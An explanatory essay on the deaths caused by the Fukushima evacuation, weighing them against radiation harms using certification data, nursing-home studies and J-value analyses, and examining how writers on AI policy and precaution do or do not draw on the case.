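# The Fukushima evacuation deaths and proportionate responses to AI accidents

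## The accident, the evacuation and how the deaths were counted

In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami caused three reactors to melt down at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant on the north-eastern coast of Japan. Over the following weeks, the authorities ordered nearly 150,000 people out of their homes. No member of the public died of acute radiation sickness, but by May 2026 Fukushima Prefecture had recorded more than 2,300 disaster-related deaths. In Japan, the term means a death that a local panel certifies as an indirect result of a disaster, for example through displacement or interrupted care. Nine in ten of those who died were over 65, and most came from places the government had told people to leave.

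Writers on AI safety and policy cite Fukushima because the response to the accident seems to have killed more people than the radiation did. How far that is true depends on what happened in those weeks and how officials and scientists arrived at the two death tolls.

### From the tsunami to the relocation orders

The magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck at 14:46 on 11 March. The running reactors shut down automatically, but their fuel kept giving off heat and had to stay under cooling water. Diesel generators replaced the lost grid supply. Fifty minutes after the earthquake, a tsunami about 14 metres high reached the plant, whose defences could withstand 5.7 metres, according to the timeline Callen and Homma compiled in *Lessons Learned in Protection of the Public*. The tsunami flooded the generators, the power panels and the cooling pumps. The Reconstruction Agency's *Response Specific to the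 Nuclear Disaster* describes how the water in Units 1 to 3 then dropped, the exposed fuel melted, and its metal cladding reacted with steam to make hydrogen. Between 12 and 15 March, explosions damaged the buildings of Units 1, 3 and 4. Wind spread the radioactive iodine and caesium that escaped, and rain brought them down, most heavily along a strip running north-west from the plant.

The prefecture first ordered an evacuation at 20:50 on 11 March, for residents within 2 km of the plant. Half an hour later the national government ordered everyone within 3 km to leave and told people between 3 and 10 km to stay indoors. It extended the evacuation zone to 10 km at 05:44 the next morning and to 20 km at 18:25, after the explosion at Unit 1. Officials had planned to draw the zones from computer forecasts of radiation dose, but the plant had no power to send the data, so they based them on the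 condition of the reactors.

In a 2012 report, the Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission (NAIIC), set up by Japan's parliament, called these orders chaotic. Many people left with only bare necessities, not knowing how serious the accident was and expecting to be home in a few days. They had to move again each time the evacuation zone widened, and some ended up in places with high radiation.

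On 15 March the government advised people between 20 and 30 km from the plant to shelter indoors to reduce their exposure. Callen and Homma say sheltering should last a day or two, but the government's advice stood for ten days, during which supermarkets closed and many residents left anyway. On 25 March the government recommended "voluntary evacuation" from the same area, and residents had to decide for themselves whether to leave, with very little information.

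Some of the worst contamination lay north-west of the plant, outside the 20 km circle. On the evening of 15 March a monitoring car in the town of Namie measured 330 microsieverts an hour, according to *Emergency Response Measures Primarily Implemented outside the Fukushima Dai-ichi Nuclear Power Station*, by the government's Investigation Committee. A millisievert (mSv) is a thousand microsieverts, and it measures radiation dose weighted by the expected harm to health. If that rate had held, a person standing outdoors would have received 20 mSv in two and a half days. In April the government made 20 mSv in a year its criterion for relocation, meaning displacement for months or years, from areas beyond 20 km. The first residents of those areas began to leave on 15 May, two months after the measurement, although the authorities had acted very fast close to the plant, before they knew the doses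 there.

NAIIC put the number of people who left under government orders at 146,520. *Health effects of radiation and other health problems* (Hasegawa, Tanigawa and colleagues, 2015), a review in *The Lancet*, reports that about 170,000 people had left by May 2011, some 20,000 of them by choice. Other official figures cover different dates and groups of people. The Investigation Committee listed 111,760 evacuees from the three official zones in May 2012. Fukushima Prefecture's regular recovery report, *ふくしま復興のあゆみ* (2026), shows displacement peaking that month at 164,865 people, including those who had lost their homes to the tsunami. In May 2026, 22,625 people were still displaced.

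### How a death gets certified

Japanese authorities first documented indirect deaths of this kind after the Kobe earthquake of 1995. The count comes from applications for condolence money, which bereaved families can make to their local government under a 1973 law. The payment is 5 million yen if the person who died was the main breadwinner and 2.5 million yen if not. For an indirect death, the family must supply a detailed account and medical certificates that trace the person's decline. Reviewers then decide whether the disaster caused the death, and the official total includes the deaths they accept.

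Jiji Press reported two weaknesses in this system in *15 Years On, Japan Still Struggles with Disaster-Related Deaths* (2026). If no relative applies, nobody investigates, so the death of a person without close family may never be counted. The central government has also set no common criteria. It publishes sample cases and court rulings for guidance, and a Cabinet Office official told Jiji Press that fixed standards could "impede flexible judgment on the front lines".

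The latest national tally, the Reconstruction Agency's *東日本大震災における震災関連死の死者数* (2026), lists 2,350 disaster-related deaths for Fukushima Prefecture up to the end of 2025, out of 3,810 nationwide. Of these 2,350 people, 2,112 were 66 or older, 234 were between 21 and 65, and four were 20 or younger. The prefecture's own count was 2,351 on 1 May 2026. The earthquake and tsunami directly killed about 1,830 other people in the prefecture, fewer than died from indirect causes.

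None of these totals separates the causes. An 80-year-old man from Namie might have lost his house in the tsunami and access to his clinic in the evacuation, then died of pneumonia in his third temporary flat in 2013. He would count as one death, and nobody could tell from the tally whether the evacuation order, the tsunami, the loss of his doctor or two years of displacement contributed most to it.

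The dates of death help a little in separating the effects of the evacuation from those of the tsunami. Iwate and Miyagi, the prefectures to the north, suffered enormous tsunami damage but had no mass nuclear evacuation, and deaths there came much sooner than in Fukushima.

| Time of death after 11 March 2011 | Iwate | Miyagi | Fukushima |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week | 97 | 234 | 115 |
| Rest of first month | 124 | 340 | 266 |
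| Second and third months | 121 | 221 | 338 |
| Rest of first year | 97 | 113 | 692 |
| After first year | 33 | 24 | 939 |
| Total | 472 | 932 | 2,350 |

In Fukushima, 40 per cent of the certified deaths came after the first year, compared with 7 per cent in Iwate and 3 per cent in Miyagi. The twelve municipalities where the government set up evacuation zones account for 2,138 of Fukushima's 2,350 certified deaths. The tsunami alone does not easily explain this pattern, and long displacement is the obvious candidate for much of the difference.

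Still, the figures are too rough to yield an exact number of evacuation deaths. The neighbouring towns of Tomioka and Okuma were both in the zone people had to leave in the first two days. Tomioka has 456 certified deaths for about 16,000 evacuees and Okuma has 132 for about 11,500, so Tomioka's rate is roughly two and a half times as high. Tomioka's people may have been older or worse hit by the tsunami, but the gap could also arise because reviewers have no common criteria and only some families apply.

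### How people died

The deaths people most often associate with the evacuation happened in the first days, among patients who could not walk. *Loss of life after evacuation* (Tanigawa, Hosoi and colleagues, 2012) reports that eight hospitals and 17 nursing-care facilities were within 20 km of the plant. Rescuers moved about 2,200 patients and residents out in a hurry, and Hasegawa and colleagues report that more than 50 died during the journey or soon after. NAIIC counted 60 patients who died in March from complications of the evacuation. The causes were hypothermia, dehydration and the worsening of existing illnesses.

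Futaba Hospital, a psychiatric hospital in Okuma, had the worst losses, and the Investigation Committee reconstructed events there almost hour by hour. On 12 March five buses took away 209 patients who could walk and all the staff except the director. About 130 patients, many of them bedridden, stayed behind, as did 98 people in an affiliated nursing home with two carers. The town believed it had emptied the hospital. An army unit on its way to help evacuate the area failed to find the emergency centre, heard of the explosion at Unit 1 and turned back.

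Soldiers reached the hospital at about 04:00 on 14 March. They had brought buses because their commanders did not know the patients were bedridden. They loaded the nursing-home residents and 34 of the patients and drove first to a health centre for radiation screening, which shelters required before admitting anyone. Staff there judged the patients too ill to change vehicles, so the soldiers drove another five hours, by a long detour, to a high school in Iwaki. The school at first refused patients who had no doctor with them. Four hospitals had agreed to take 82 people, but nobody had told the prefecture's emergency centre. When unloading began at about 21:35, eight of the 30 Futaba patients on board were dead.

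The next day a second unit collected 47 patients and then left, because its dosimeters were sounding and its female nurses had to stay under a limit of 5 mSv. A third unit took seven more and reported the rescue complete, unaware of another 35 people in a separate building, who had to wait until after midnight. Of the 89 patients in these three groups, seven were dead on arrival. According to *Many Fukushima hospital patients died during botched rescue operation*, a 2012 news report, 40 of the hospital's 340 patients and 10 of the nursing home's residents had died by the end of March 2011.

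Almost all of this could have been avoided without anyone staying in the zone permanently. Callen and Homma point out that contamination on skin or clothing posed no significant danger to anyone off the site, and that gloves and masks would have protected the staff who handled the patients. No one had planned for the complete evacuation of a hospital. But the patients might not have been safe if left where they were. Four died in the hospital while they waited, after nearly all the staff had gone. Bedridden patients can't shelter in place without nurses, deliveries and ambulances, and an evacuation order removes these along with the residents.

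The hospital deaths are a small part of the total, as only 115 of Fukushima's certified deaths fall in the first week. Most came later, among older people who had survived the journey. Hasegawa and colleagues report that mortality among evacuated older people in need of care roughly tripled in the first three months and then stayed about one and a half times as high as before the accident. Pneumonia was the main cause, and the reviewers blame repeated moves and changes of surroundings. The health of evacuees in general also declined. The share with high blood pressure rose from 54 to 60 per cent and the share with diabetes from 10 to 12 per cent, with no such rise among people who had stayed at home. In a 2011 survey, nearly 15 per cent of adults from the evacuation zones reported serious psychological distress, compared with a usual 3 per cent.

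The review's conclusion about evacuation is narrower than its figures might suggest. Hasegawa and colleagues warn of the dangers of *unplanned* evacuation and relocation for hospital patients and older people in care, and they ask health professionals to balance protection from radiation against other risks. They do not say that the government should have left people in place. A second review led by Hasegawa, published in *Clinical Oncology* in 2016, reached much the same view. It judged that the authorities had controlled the direct effects of radiation fairly well given the severity of the accident, and it listed other serious harms, including deaths during evacuation and higher mortality among displaced older people.

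### The radiation toll

No worker or resident developed acute radiation sickness. Hasegawa and colleagues put the average dose among emergency workers at 11.9 mSv. Individual doses exceeded 100 mSv for 173 workers and 250 mSv for six, and none reached 1,000 mSv. By September 2014, five workers had died at the site, three of heart attacks, one of a torn aorta and one in a landslide.

In 2018 Japan's labour ministry accepted for the first time that radiation had caused a Fukushima worker's death. The man, who was in his fifties, had measured radiation at the plant and later died of lung cancer. The ministry made the decision under the workers' compensation scheme, which pays if the dose and timing make a link plausible enough. Like the certification of a disaster-related death, the decision was an administrative finding about one person, and no test could have shown that radiation caused his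 tumour.

Residents received far less radiation than the workers. The prefecture has estimated external doses over the first four months for about 467,000 people, of whom 93.8 per cent received under 2 mSv. The United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) concluded in its 2020/2021 report that no documented harm to residents' health was directly attributable to radiation from the accident, and that any future effect would probably be too small to detect.

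People dispute whether the Fukushima accident caused thyroid cancer. Children's thyroids take up radioactive iodine, and many children developed the disease after the Chernobyl accident of 1986. By the end of 2025, the prefecture's screening programme had found 367 confirmed or suspected cases among people who were about 18 or younger at the time of the Fukushima accident. UNSCEAR attributes the high number to the screening, because sensitive ultrasound picks up small tumours that would otherwise go unnoticed. The doses fit that explanation. According to Hasegawa and colleagues, direct thyroid measurements were three to five times lower than UNSCEAR's first estimates.

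Any larger death toll from radiation has to come from a model, and nearly always from the linear no-threshold model. This is the assumption that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, however small the dose. The arithmetic is short:

expected extra deaths = number of people × average dose × risk per unit of dose

If 10,000 people each receive 2 mSv, their doses add up to 20 sieverts. Radiation-protection bodies use a risk of very roughly 5 per cent per sievert, which implies one extra cancer death. Around 2,000 of these people will die of cancer anyway, so no survey could detect the extra death.

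It is uncertain whether that death is real. *Long-term effects of radiation exposure on health* (Kamiya et al., 2015) reports that cancer risk clearly increases above 0.1 to 0.2 gray, which is about 100 to 200 mSv for this kind of radiation, but that the effect is unclear at or below 0.1 gray. Nearly every resident of Fukushima falls in that lower range. Regulators still have a good reason to assume that risk rises in a straight line with dose, because a cautious assumption is suitable for setting safety limits. It is much less suitable for counting deaths, because a small error in a tiny risk becomes large when multiplied by millions of people.

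In *Worldwide health effects of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear accident*, Ten Hoeve and Jacobson (2012) simulated the fallout and estimated that it would eventually cause 130 cancer deaths worldwide, with a range from 15 to 1,100. Beyea, Lyman and von Hippel (2013) redid the calculation to include long-term doses from contaminated ground, and thought a figure closer to 1,000 was more likely. If there is a threshold below which radiation does no harm, the true number could be close to zero.

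Even the highest of these figures is below 2,350, but a ratio between certified and modelled deaths would mean little. The certified deaths are of known people, but their cause is in doubt, because some were so frail that they might have died within months anyway. Other deaths that belong in the count are missing because no relative applied. Nobody will ever identify the people in a modelled death toll, which depends on an assumption about low doses that no one can check at this scale. A woman who dies of pneumonia at 88 also loses fewer years than a man who gets a fatal cancer at 60, so some analysts compare the average loss of life expectancy instead. The J-value does this to test whether a safety measure costs more than the life it saves is worth.

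The two tolls are also hard to compare because the residents' low doses are for a population that had largely left the most dangerous area. The radiation toll may be so small partly because the evacuation worked, and finding out how much it helped requires estimating the doses people would have received if they had stayed home.

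## Whether the evacuation did more harm than staying would have done

The most thorough estimates of the harm that leaving prevented and the harm it caused are for a few nursing homes in Minamisoma, a coastal city north of the plant. Most of these homes were 20 to 30 km from the plant, where the government had told people to shelter indoors. Nobody ordered the homes to evacuate, but they all did within two weeks, because of fear of radiation and because food, petrol and medical supplies were running short.

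### The nursing homes

*Mortality Risk amongst Nursing Home Residents Evacuated after the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (Nomura, Gilmour and colleagues, 2013) covers 715 people admitted to five of the city's eight nursing homes in the five years before the earthquake, 328 of whom were living there when it struck. Residents died at a rate of about 15 per 100 a year before the disaster and about 40 per 100 a year afterwards. The rate after the disaster was 2.68 times the rate before it, with a 95 per cent interval of 2.04 to 3.49.

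The death rate after the first move was 1.94 times the rate after later moves (hazard ratio, 95 per cent interval 1.07 to 3.49). This ratio does not measure the risk of moving compared with staying. Part of the difference between first and later moves may arise because the frailest residents died after the first one. The distance travelled made no measurable difference to the death rate.

All five homes moved, so Nomura and colleagues could not separate the effects of the move from the shock of the earthquake. *Public health after a nuclear disaster* describes a later study that had a comparison group and followed 1,215 care-home residents until 2013. The study found that residents who left at the time of the disaster had 3.37 times the risk of death of those who did not (1.66 to 6.81).

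In *Was the Risk from Nursing-Home Evacuation ... Higher than the Radiation Risk?*, Murakami, Ono and colleagues (2015) compared this harm with that of radiation for 191 residents and 184 staff from three of the same homes. They measured both harms as loss of life expectancy, added up over everyone in the homes, so 100 people losing ten days each would total 1,000 person-days.

In the 90 days after the disaster, residents of the three Minamisoma homes died about eight times as fast as before. In two homes that did not evacuate in Soma, the next city up the coast, the death rate rose about two and a half times. At these rates, after adjustment for age, sex and need for care, a home with 100 residents would lose about 21 in three months if it moved and eight if it stayed. Murakami and colleagues calculated that the Minamisoma residents lost 11,000 person-days, or about two months each. At the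 Soma death rates, the same residents would have lost 880 person-days, so the move itself accounts for roughly 10,000.

Next they estimated the harm from radiation in four scenarios. In the rapid evacuation, which is close to what happened, everyone left on 22 March. In the planned evacuation, everyone waited until 20 June, which would have given the places receiving them time to prepare. In the other two scenarios, everyone stayed and received either 20 or 100 mSv in the first year. Those doses are the bottom and top of the range that the International Commission on Radiological Protection recommends for emergencies.

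| Scenario | Residents' loss from moving (person-days) | Residents' loss from radiation | Staff's loss from radiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid evacuation, 22 March | 11,000 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Planned evacuation, 20 June | Unknown | 1.7 | 26 |
| Stay, 20 mSv | None | 100 | 1,000 |
| Stay, 100 mSv | None | 530 | 5,300 |

Leaving in March rather than June spared each resident about 0.4 mSv and each staff member about 0.6 mSv. This saved the whole group about 27 person-days of life, while the residents lost 10,000 by moving. Even with a dose of 100 mSv, the residents would have lost only a twentieth as much life as they did from the rapid evacuation.

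Age explains much of this. At 100 mSv, a woman of 20 loses 49 days of life expectancy on average and a woman of 80 loses 1.4, because most radiation cancers take longer to develop than the older woman has left to live. Young carers therefore had the most to gain from leaving, and the patients who could not manage without them had the most to lose.

The comparison has weaknesses. Murakami and colleagues chose these three homes for reasons such as location and type, but the homes also had the three highest hazard ratios in the earlier study. A wider sample would have shown a smaller loss per resident. The "unknown" in the table is a bigger problem, because nobody has measured how many residents would have died from poor care or missing supplies if they had waited until June. The figure of 27 person-days covers only the radiation.

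### Whether years of relocation were worth the cost

Nursing-home residents were a small and very frail part of the displaced population. The main case against relocating everyone else comes from Philip Thomas, a professor of risk management at the University of Bristol, who bases it on his J-value method. The J-value is the cost of a safety measure divided by the most it would be reasonable to spend on it, so a measure with a J-value above 1 costs too much.

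To find the reasonable maximum, the method uses an index of life quality that rises with both income and life expectancy. Spackman (2009), in *Review of the J-value literature*, written for Britain's safety regulator, gives an early version:

Q = G^q × X

G is average income per head, X is remaining life expectancy, and q sets the importance of income relative to length of life. Paying for safety lowers G and raises X. The spending is reasonable as long as Q does not fall. Without discounting, and with the cost spread evenly over people's remaining lives, this works out as:

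maximum reasonable cost per person = annual income × years of life gained ÷ q

Suppose income is 4 million yen, roughly Japan's output per head, and q is 0.18, about the figure Thomas's group derived for Britain in 2009. A year of life is then worth about 22 million yen. Thomas's *J-value Guidance on Radiation Risk for Government, Media and Public* estimates that the worst-affected people would have lost about three months of life if they had stayed for the six years it took the dose to fall to 20 mSv a year. On these round numbers, it would be reasonable to spend up to 5.6 million yen to move each of them, and less to move anyone else.

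Waddington, Thomas and colleagues (2017), in *J-value assessment of relocation measures following the nuclear power plant accidents*, concluded that the long-term relocation of 160,000 people after Fukushima was not justified. Even after Chernobyl, they could justify only 9 to 22 per cent of the 335,000 relocations. The University of Bristol's *Homes should not be abandoned after a big nuclear accident* puts the threshold for justifying relocation at Chernobyl at about nine months of lost life expectancy, three times the loss Thomas estimates for the worst-affected people at Fukushima.

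Thomas and Waddington (2019), in *Fallacies in criticisms of the J-value*, call the method "fully objective", which is too strong. The early version gets q from how people divide their time between work and leisure, and assumes that this division suits them best. The index covers only income and length of life, so it leaves out non-fatal illness, fear and the loss of a home town. Spackman judged the method "too simplistic" to compete with the usual British approach, which asks people what they would pay to reduce a small risk of death. Thomas and Waddington reply that the official British figure rests on a survey of only 167 people.

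This dispute matters less for Fukushima than it seems to. Spackman also found that the J-value method used a value for preventing a death two to three times as high as that of Britain's transport department, so the department's figure would have made relocation look even worse. In a separate study, the economist Oka found that most of Japan's protective measures after the accident, which included relocation, food limits and decontamination, cost more than 100 million yen per year of life saved, over four times the 22 million in the example above.

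The J-value result, though, is about long-term relocation, and it uses doses that nobody knew in the first days. Thomas told The Japan Times (2016) that relocation had done more harm than good, but added, "this is with hindsight and we are not blaming the authorities."

### Deaths from closing the reactors

The largest estimate of deaths from the response to Fukushima is of deaths caused by higher electricity prices, not by the evacuation. It comes from *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021). By May 2012 Japan had stopped all its reactors and was burning more imported fossil fuel. Household electricity prices rose by up to 38 per cent in some regions.

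Each region had one regulated supplier, and prices jumped at different times and by different amounts, partly depending on how much nuclear power the region had used. The economists could therefore compare 21 cities month by month from 2007 to 2014. Most home heating in Japan runs on electricity. Households cut their electricity use one or two months after a price rise, most sharply in winter, and very cold weather killed more people where prices had gone up.

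Neidell and colleagues estimate at least 1,280 extra deaths in the 21 cities between 2011 and 2014, and more than 4,500 nationwide. The national figure is much less certain because the cities hold 28 per cent of Japan's population, and the figure is roughly what you get by assuming the same effect on everyone else. Small towns may have had older residents or different heating. The spending data also leave out people who live alone, so the economists could not see how they cut back.

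The paper compares its estimate of deaths from stopping nuclear production with a projection of 130 radiation deaths, and leaves out the deaths among evacuees. An earlier version, *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), concluded that the stoppage had contributed to more deaths than the accident. Even if that is right, these deaths resulted from the backlash against nuclear power rather than the evacuation, since Japan could have evacuated the towns around Fukushima Daiichi and kept reactors elsewhere running.

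### What officials knew and feared

All these studies rely on information that officials did not have in March 2011. The government could not measure the fallout properly from the air. An inquiry report published by Japan's Cabinet Secretariat describes how a monitoring team went to a sports park to meet a military helicopter and found it had already left. The explosion at Unit 3 on 14 March then prevented further flights, and the science ministry took its first aerial measurements beyond 30 km on 25 March.

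On the same day, Shunsuke Kondo, the chairman of Japan's Atomic Energy Commission, gave the prime minister a 20-page worst-case scenario. The main fear was that the spent fuel pool at Unit 4 would dry out and catch fire, which could release most of its radioactive material. According to The Japan Times (2012), places up to 170 km away might have become permanent evacuation zones, and the government might have had to help people leave areas as far as 250 km away, including central Tokyo. BMK, Austria's climate ministry, puts the number of people in these areas at 50 million.

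The scenario can't have influenced the first evacuation orders, which came two weeks earlier. Kondo later told The Japan Times (2012) that it was "total fiction", meant to work out what might be needed to stop the crisis escalating. But it shows how bad an outcome a senior official thought worth planning for while the reactors were still out of control. A retrospective in The Japan Times (2021) suggests that luck, including the wind direction, played a large part in avoiding something worse.

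This uncertainty was a good reason to move most people. A healthy adult can usually survive a few bad nights in a school gym, and if the release had been larger, avoiding it might have been well worth that hardship. The uncertainty was a much weaker reason to move bedridden patients without proper care, because the move was deadlier for them than a dose of 100 mSv would have been.

The radiation toll was low partly because people were evacuated, but Murakami and Thomas both accounted for this by estimating the doses people would have received by staying. Still, their estimates assume the release that actually happened, and officials had to allow for a worse one.

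Staying also carried dangers besides radiation. *Towards a Long-Term Strategy for Voluntary-Based Internal Radiation Contamination Monitoring* reports that Minamisoma's population fell from 71,561 to 7,107 by 22 March, although the government had told people in part of the city to stay indoors. Two of the five nursing homes that Nomura and colleagues studied had no heating and struggled to provide meals before they evacuated. Mortality rose sharply among residents of both, and some of the harm may have begun before the evacuation. This makes the Soma homes an imperfect comparison, because Soma was outside the sheltering zone.

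### The order, its execution and the years away

Whether to order an evacuation, how to carry it out and how long to keep people away were separate decisions, and the case against each is different.

The first evacuation order is the easiest to defend. Reactors were failing, nobody could predict the release, and most residents could leave for a few days at fairly low risk. The order's main fault was that it treated hospital patients the same as people living at home. *Implications of the evacuation of hospitalized patients in a nuclear emergency* (Yasuda, 2023) argues that the decision to evacuate a patient should depend on the patient's health rather than on geography or the state of the plant.

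The evidence is clearest that the evacuation was carried out badly. Anyone could have foreseen, without knowing the radiation dose, that frail people would need suitable vehicles, and beds and medical care when they arrived. Three of the homes in Nomura's study moved their residents about 300 km without government help. The places that took them in had only thin floor mattresses, and medical supplies stopped for three days. Yet in a national survey, 54 of Fukushima's 59 municipalities had reported having evacuation strategies for older people in 2006.

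Mortality also varied widely between homes. In one, it roughly tripled compared with before the earthquake (hazard ratio 2.88, 1.74 to 4.76), and residents moved nearly three times on average. Another home showed no sign of a rise (0.77, 0.34 to 1.76). That home had heating, good food supplies, its own medical service and government help, and its residents moved only once.

This suggests, but doesn't prove, that good planning could have saved as many lives as a decision to stay. The home with no rise in mortality was a rehabilitation facility, whose residents may have been healthier, and only six of its 87 residents died during the study. Another home also had government help and suitable vehicles, yet its hazard ratio was 2.37. Its residents needed more intensive care, and its director thought the journey had been harder on them.

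The years of displacement probably did more harm in total, since most of Fukushima's certified deaths came after the first three months. The long displacement is also harder to excuse as a response to uncertainty, because officials had measurements by then. The government's relocation criterion of 20 mSv a year was the lowest level in the international emergency range, and Murakami and colleagues trace it to limits for radiation workers. Four and a half years after the accident, about 85,000 of the 111,000 people the government had moved had still not returned, according to the University of Bristol. Japan's Ministry of the Environment records that the last evacuation orders outside the most restricted areas ended in March 2020.

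The cost-benefit evidence suggests that the government should have let most people return much sooner, and probably should not have relocated many of them at all. It is less certain how many lives that would have saved. *Symposium on evacuation and shelter-in-place strategies in nuclear disasters* (2026) names prolonged evacuation as a possible reason for Fukushima's high share of disaster-related deaths, but concludes that there is too little data to understand these deaths fully.

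## What AI safety and policy writers take from Fukushima

Almost nobody who writes about AI cites the evacuation deaths. Some writers on nuclear power and on precaution in general argue that the response at Fukushima killed more people than the radiation did. When people writing about AI bring up Fukushima, they usually mean the backlash against nuclear energy or the complacency before the meltdowns. Those who warn against overreacting to AI tend to use other examples, such as Covid, or give no example at all.

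### Who uses the evacuation deaths

The Foundation for Economic Education (FEE), an American free-market group, published the plainest version of the argument. Its article warns that "overreaction can be more costly than the original problem" and that precaution can turn into panic. As evidence, it quotes George Johnson of The New York Times, who wrote that radiation had killed nobody but the stress of the evacuation had killed about 1,600 people. Johnson's figure looks like an early official count of disaster-related deaths, which never separated the evacuation from other causes. The article criticizes acting on fears before a problem is proven, and it isn't about AI.

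Specialists in nuclear power draw narrower conclusions. In *What was deadly at Fukushima?*, Grimston blames the response for the human misery but exempts "the immediate precautionary evacuation". He blames what came after that evacuation and, "ironically", what came before it. *Resilient Design in Nuclear Energy* (2023), a review of the accident, recommends that emergency planners weigh the risks and benefits of each protective action. It also suggests using data from wildfires, hurricanes and floods, which force people to evacuate far more often than reactor accidents do.

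Adam Thierer, a technology analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, provides the closest link to AI. His *How much precaution is wise* (2019) introduces two case studies against the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should restrict a new technology until someone shows it to be safe. The cases are Golden Rice, a genetically engineered crop that opponents delayed for years, and Japan's retreat from nuclear power. The full essay, HumanProgress' *How many lives are lost due to the precautionary principle*, relies on Neidell and colleagues' estimate of deaths from higher electricity prices. The backlash against nuclear power caused these deaths, not the evacuation. The essay also wrongly states that Japan decided "to entirely abandon nuclear energy", since Japan began restarting reactors in 2015.

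Three years later, in *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), Thierer presented AI policy as a choice between the precautionary principle and a "proactionary" one. He has since attacked a Californian bill on advanced AI models. According to R Street Institute's *Applying the Precautionary Principle to AI Will Kill Tech Progress*, he wants rules that treat new algorithms as "innocent until proven guilty". That summary of his case mentions neither Fukushima nor nuclear power. Thierer has used Fukushima to argue against precaution, but he doesn't seem to have used it in his arguments about AI.

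### How AI governance uses nuclear history

AI researchers often compare AI with nuclear technology, but mostly with nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and Fukushima never comes up.

Hatz sorts the works into four areas. Some draw on the 1940s, for example the Baruch Plan, a failed American proposal to put all dangerous nuclear activity under an international body. Others adapt Cold War strategy. One proposal, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", would have rival powers deter each other from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage the computing facilities it requires. In a large third group, writers debate whether AI needs its own version of the International Atomic Energy Agency. In the fourth, which is relatively new, they study nuclear power stations and other dangerous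 industries as models for domestic safety rules.

Fukushima would belong in this last area, but the works there deal with preventing accidents, paying for them and learning from them. Some would require developers to prove that their systems keep risks below a set threshold. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, takes nuclear power and aviation as models for reporting and investigating AI accidents. According to Hatz, Ortega wants developers to settle in advance which events they must report. The works in this area barely discuss whether a government's emergency measures might hurt people.

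Critics often object that AI is too different from nuclear technology for such comparisons to be useful, because software is hard to detect, private companies build it, and it has thousands of uses. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the two things aren't closely alike, because it can supply concepts, lead people to consider bold proposals, or warn of what doesn't work. The evacuation deaths would be a warning of that kind.

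They would also avoid part of a problem that Hatz takes from the philosopher Toby Ord, which is that history does not directly show what would have happened otherwise. We cannot observe, for example, how the 1940s would have gone if the Baruch Plan had succeeded. But Murakami and colleagues did estimate the harm that staying would have caused at a few nursing homes near Fukushima. Fukushima is still a single accident, so the lessons from it are weak.

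### Responses that carry their own risks

A proportionate response is one whose expected harm and cost are justified by the harm it is expected to prevent. Critics of AI regulation think many proposed rules fail this test. When a bill in Hawaii applied the precautionary principle to AI and put the burden of proof on innovators, Reason's *AI Regulators Are More Likely To Run Amok Than Is AI* called the principle "a laser-focused way to kill off any new technology". The American Enterprise Institute's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) argues that regulators designed their precautionary frameworks for older "big data" systems and that, because language models work differently, rules for specific uses would probably manage the risk better than general ones.

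Among the critics, Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* comes closest to the logic of the evacuation deaths. It reviews *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want an international ban on building superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. They would have a coalition of states destroy rogue data centres, by air strike if necessary. The reviewer objects that enforcing this would put the world on "a permanent wartime footing". Enforcement could itself kill people, as the evacuation did in Fukushima, though the reviewer compares it to war.

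Other writers draw on the Covid pandemic. Lind (2026) makes the comparison in his title, *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*. An older post on a forum for effective altruists, many of whom work on AI risk, also drew on Covid, though its subject was nuclear war. The post, *Overreacting to current events can be very costly*, predicted that if Russia used a nuclear weapon in Ukraine, effective altruists would lose more from trying to avoid the danger than from the danger itself.

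The evacuation deaths would be weaker evidence against AI regulation than its opponents might expect. A law that makes a company test its model before release is more like Fukushima's sea defences than its evacuation, because both are meant to prevent harm before an accident starts. The defences were too low, and raising them would not have required moving any patients. Safety rules can still lead to deaths by delaying something useful, but Golden Rice is a better example of that.

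When nobody can estimate the odds, a standard defence of precaution is the "maximin" rule, which means choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, recommends this rule for AI. If unregulated AI might cause a catastrophe, and regulated AI would at worst be late and expensive, the rule favours regulation. The rule works only if someone has checked the worst outcome of both options. The order to evacuate Futaba Hospital was a precaution that could itself kill people, and so is an AI ban that relies on air strikes.

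Within AI safety, the researcher Tegan Maharaj has made this point most directly. In her April 2025 talk, *Disaster Preparedness for AI Safety* (Maharaj, 2025), she told colleagues that she no longer thought they could prevent every AI disaster. She asked for interventions that "themselves have very low risk" and suggested that the field had not thought about this enough. For example, work on making AI systems obey people can also make them more capable, and bad actors can use the results of safety tests to improve their own systems.

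Maharaj's list includes AI-free zones, warning systems, drills, quarantine protocols and off switches. She doubts that anyone would press an off switch while the economy depended on the system, so she thinks people need a working human backup first. Her background is in ecology, and she draws on climate disasters but doesn't mention Fukushima. Her point about backups still fits what happened at Futaba Hospital, where the authorities removed nearly all the staff before they had arranged care for the patients elsewhere.

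### Fear of the backlash

One prominent AI text that does cite Fukushima is about public opinion. *The United States Must Avoid AI’s Chernobyl Moment* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, appeared in full in Just Security. It argues that one large AI disaster could turn the public against the technology, bring in heavy regulation and let China overtake the United States.

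The article's evidence comes from three nuclear accidents. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, American support for nuclear power fell, and by 1984 nearly two-thirds of Americans opposed expanding it. The article links that accident to a 72 per cent decline in reactor construction worldwide. After Chernobyl, countries were over 90 per cent less likely to build nuclear plants than before. After Fukushima, Japan halted plans for new reactors and Germany closed all 17 of its own, which increased its dependence on Russian fossil fuels. The article does not mention the people who died in and after the Fukushima evacuation.

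These figures probably overstate the effect of the accidents. American utilities were already cancelling reactor orders in the mid-1970s, as costs rose and demand for electricity slowed. Germany first passed a law to phase out nuclear power in 2002, nine years before Fukushima. Accidents helped opponents of nuclear power, but the industry was also vulnerable for other reasons. An AI industry with more than a billion users might be harder to stop.

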